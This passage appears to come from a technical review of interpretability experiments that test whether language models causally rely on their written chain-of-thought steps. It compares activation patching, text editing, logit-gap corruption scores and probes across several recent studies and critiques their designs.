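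They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on three tasks. Versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than the base versions in all nine comparisons. On a task about statements that defy common sense, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 with this training and 0.24 without it. The base versions saw three worked examples in the prompt and the others saw none, so the prompts may explain some of the difference.

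A more basic limitation is that the score doesn't depend on whether the stated reason is true. If an answer and its explanation both depend on the word "parents", their maps could match well even if the explanation gets that word's role backwards. A useful control would give the model a false explanation for the same answer and check whether that explanation's map matches less well. Yeo and colleagues compared their score with other measures and with ratings of how plausible the explanations were, but neither comparison tests this.

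Li and colleagues trained explainer models to predict the results of patches. These models avoid this problem because each of their explanations is either right or wrong. But the explanations describe what an intervention does, which users rarely want to know.

### Patching a step that the model wrote

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is usually called a chain of thought. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether models use the individual steps, on problems made of facts about invented names. Suppose the prompt says that the mentor of Blick is Tarn, the rival of Tarn is Sove and the rival of Osk is Vellin. Asked for the rival of Blick's mentor, the model writes "Step 1: Tarn", then "Step 2: Sove", and answers "Sove". The test of the first step goes like this:

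1. Change the prompt so that Blick's mentor is Osk. Let the model write "Step 1: Osk" and save its activations at that name.
2. Run the original prompt. When the model has written "Step 1: Tarn", replace the activations at "Tarn" in one layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the model continue. If it uses what the step says, it should now answer "Vellin".

As with the Louvre donor, general damage is unlikely to produce the predicted answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on problems with two to six steps, with patches in layer 8 of 36:

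| Intervention | Share of runs with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

Patching the stated step worked nearly as well as patching the fact behind it, so the model used most of these steps to reach its answer. The effect disappeared by layer 20, presumably because information from the step had already moved to later tokens. In another control, the donor name came from a different problem and did not appear in the prompt. The model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of runs.

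### Patching compared with editing the text

For the last row of the table, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed "Tarn" to "Osk" in the text, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 111 matched cases, the model gave the predicted answer only after a text edit, and in 14 it did so only after a patch. The difference between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 on six-step problems. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their reasoning, so its scores are best read as upper bounds.

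Patching may also understate reliance. The patch replaces activations in one layer, but the layers before it still process the token as "Tarn". Later tokens can read those layers, so they receive a mixture of the two names. After a text edit, every layer processes "Osk". Patching in layer 4, which leaves fewer layers untouched, gave a slightly higher figure of 78.3%, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

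A text edit shows whether the model's answer depends on what the step says, by any route, while a patch shows whether that dependence passes through particular activations. If the question is whether someone can trust the written steps as a guide to the answer, a model that rereads its own text and follows it should count as relying on that text, and it does under a text edit. A patch is better evidence for a claim about how the model uses the step internally.

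Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less than Qwen3-4B did. Patching gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems, while the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Text editing gave scores 9 to 19 points higher than patching at each length, so its scores also fell on longer problems.

Part of this decline may come from the model's mistakes. To reach the predicted answer, the model has to complete the altered chain correctly, which is harder for a weak model when many steps remain. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only problems that the model had answered correctly and in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one.

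### A pilot that found little dependence

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, reached a much more negative conclusion using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They replaced activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a prompt without the reasoning, and measured the fall in the log-probability of a fixed answer. They then did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. Writing $r$ for the fall from patching the reasoning and $c$ for the fall in the control, and counting any rise as zero, the score is

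$$\text{influence of the reasoning} = \frac{r - c}{r + c}$$

If $c$ is at least as large as $r$, the score is zero. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching the control lowers it by 1, the score is 2 / 4, or 0.5. Falls of 0.3 and 0.1 would also give 0.5, so the score measures how large the reasoning's effect is relative to the control's, not how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

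Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report an average score of 0.166, but the scores they list for individual prompts average 0.142. They interpret the reported average as evidence that the model mostly bypasses its reasoning. Four of the eight prompts scored zero, including the two that asked which country Paris is the capital of. The highest score, 0.564, came from a logic question with a wrong answer.

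Eight prompts are too few to support a general claim, and the design has more serious problems. The researchers wrote the reasoning themselves, so the test is weak evidence about reasoning the model would have produced. Both versions of each prompt also end with the answer, as in "Final answer: 120", so the model could copy it without using the reasoning. For that prompt, the log-probability of "120" was about −21, a probability of less than one in a billion, perhaps because the test scored a second "120" placed directly after the first.

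The prompt without reasoning also has no tokens that correspond to the reasoning, so the positions in the two prompts have no natural pairing. Finally, the score averages over layers, which can hide a strong effect in a few of them. On four of the prompts, some layers reached the maximum score of 1. The pilot is therefore weak evidence against the larger study.

### Corrupting a step and reading the logit gap

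Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, change the text of a step and read the logit gap. They might alter "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", for example. They then delete all later steps and compare the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong token with the gap after the full, correct reasoning. Their score, Normalized Logit Difference Decay, is

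$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{corrupt}}}{|G_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

The score is the percentage drop in the logit gap when the reasoning is corrupted, so a negative score means that the corrupted reasoning strengthened the preference for the right answer. The calculation first divides both gaps by the typical spread of the model's logits to make models comparable, but this doesn't change the score, because the spread is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

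All three models answered at least 99% of the problems in these two tasks correctly, but their scores differed greatly:

| Model | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

When we corrupt a step in the model's stated reasoning, we change the text and don't overwrite any activations. Every component can respond to the new text, and the model may detect the error or work out the answer again from the question. Disrupting a circuit instead keeps the text the same and lets us choose which components receive false information. A high score shows that the answer depends on the text from that step onwards, but it doesn't identify a circuit, because the score would be the same whichever heads or MLP blocks were responsible.

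Deleting the later steps makes the score harder to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low score could mean that the model doesn't rely on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. A high score could come from deleting the later steps rather than from the error. They also report that a step's influence usually peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and then fades. On the logic puzzles, however, two of the three models were most sensitive at the last step.

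Ye and colleagues take Gemma's negative score to mean that the model already had its answer and the reasoning interfered, but there are other possible explanations. The puzzles have only two possible answers, and changing "every" to "no" in a step could sometimes add support for a correct answer of "false". Shortening the chain of reasoning may also change the model's confidence, whatever the steps contain. Deleting the same steps without introducing an error would help separate these effects.

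*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes another text-editing test, which adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step and then makes the model answer immediately. The paper calls steps with little effect on the answer "decorative". The test also alters the surrounding steps, which helps when two steps carry the same information and either would be enough.

### When the answer forms

If a model already has its answer before it starts writing, the reasoning it writes can't be how it got there. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested when models reach their answers to problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained probes to read the values of A and B from the activations at each token and layer of nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

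Before the written reasoning began, no probe recovered A more than 26% of the time in any model. For B, which takes only one addition, the best accuracy was between 29% and 67%. Once the models were writing, probes recovered both values at least 93% of the time. B appeared first, then A, shortly before the model wrote them down.

A probe can miss information or find information that the model doesn't use, so Kudo and colleagues also patched activations from other problems into Qwen2.5-7B. Patches in the written reasoning could switch the final answer to the answer to the other problem, whereas patches in the original problem statement had little effect. The answer depended mostly on the latest equation that contained the necessary value, such as "A = 1 + 5".

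The format of the task partly explains this. The model copies out each equation before solving it, so by the end it no longer needs the original problem. The researchers also held the written text fixed during each patch, so changing the problem could not alter the later steps. But patching "B = 2 + 3" in the problem also had almost no effect on the value the model wrote for B soon afterwards. Together with the probes, this is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B solves these problems as it writes.

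A model can use its written reasoning steps through the same features it uses to answer directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing. Removing the features common to both had a similarly large effect on each way of answering. Removing the features active only during written reasoning had almost no additional effect. The shared features could still respond to the written steps, so this doesn't show that the steps are unnecessary.

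### Why the results differ

Whether a model uses its written reasoning probably depends most on the task. A model that has stored the fact that Paris is in France can state it without reasoning. But it has no stored answer to who the rival of Blick's mentor is, and a chain of several lookups is hard to complete without writing anything down. Studies that choose problems like the second will tend to find that models use their reasoning. They show that models can rely on written steps, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

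The effect of model size is harder to judge because the studies use different tasks. The pilot's model is the smallest, but its prompts are also the easiest and already contain the answers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that the larger of two models relied more on its steps, but two models from one family can't establish a trend. Kudo and colleagues found that size made little difference in their arithmetic study, where the values appeared in the same equations for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues got very different scores from models of similar size on the same puzzles.

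The result also depends on the donor run. Activations from a run with a different reasoning step carry specific new information, so they can change the answer to an alternative predicted in advance. Activations from a prompt with no reasoning mostly remove information, which the model may be able to recover from the question.

The result also depends on what the test measures. If corrupting a step reduces the logit gap from 4 to 1, the NLDD score is 75, but a test that counts changed answers records no effect because the answer stays the same. A model may also correct the corrupted step and then give its original answer. A test that checks only the final answer would then wrongly suggest that the model had not used its reasoning.

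### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, raise the more fundamental objection that altering a reasoning step can change how the model uses it. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the reasoning includes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second "511" to "611" and checked whether the model then wrote "641", as it should if it was adding 30 to the number just before it.

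The model wrote the altered result in only 21.1% of cases. On its own, this suggests that the model mostly doesn't use the step. Kang and colleagues then repeated the test with the model's attention fixed to patterns recorded from 20 other sums without errors. This time the model wrote the altered result in 73.3% of cases. With patterns from sums with errors, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention doesn't by itself produce the increase.

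The effect also depended on the layer. Patching the altered number into the middle layers, from about 5 to 19, usually produced the altered result, while patching earlier or later layers usually left the original one. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then shifts its attention away from the altered number. If so, the 21.1% figure understates how much the model relies on that number when there is no inconsistency.

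This differs from compensation in circuits, where other components restore the same behaviour after an ablation. Here a single wrong digit was enough to cause the change, which affects whether the written reasoning describes what the model is doing. When the researchers let the model continue freely after an error, it openly corrected the mistake in 73% of 60 sampled continuations. In another 23%, it reached the right answer by adding an unnecessary step or by ignoring what it had just written.

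The results don't prove that the model has one mechanism for normal use and another for tests. It may always compare the two copies of "511" and look elsewhere when they disagree. In an ordinary run they agree, so this check would have no visible effect. Fixing the attention is also artificial and may make the model depend on a number more than it normally would.

A low score after changing one copy of a number is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Changing every copy is a simple further test. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies of "511", the model wrote the altered result every time.
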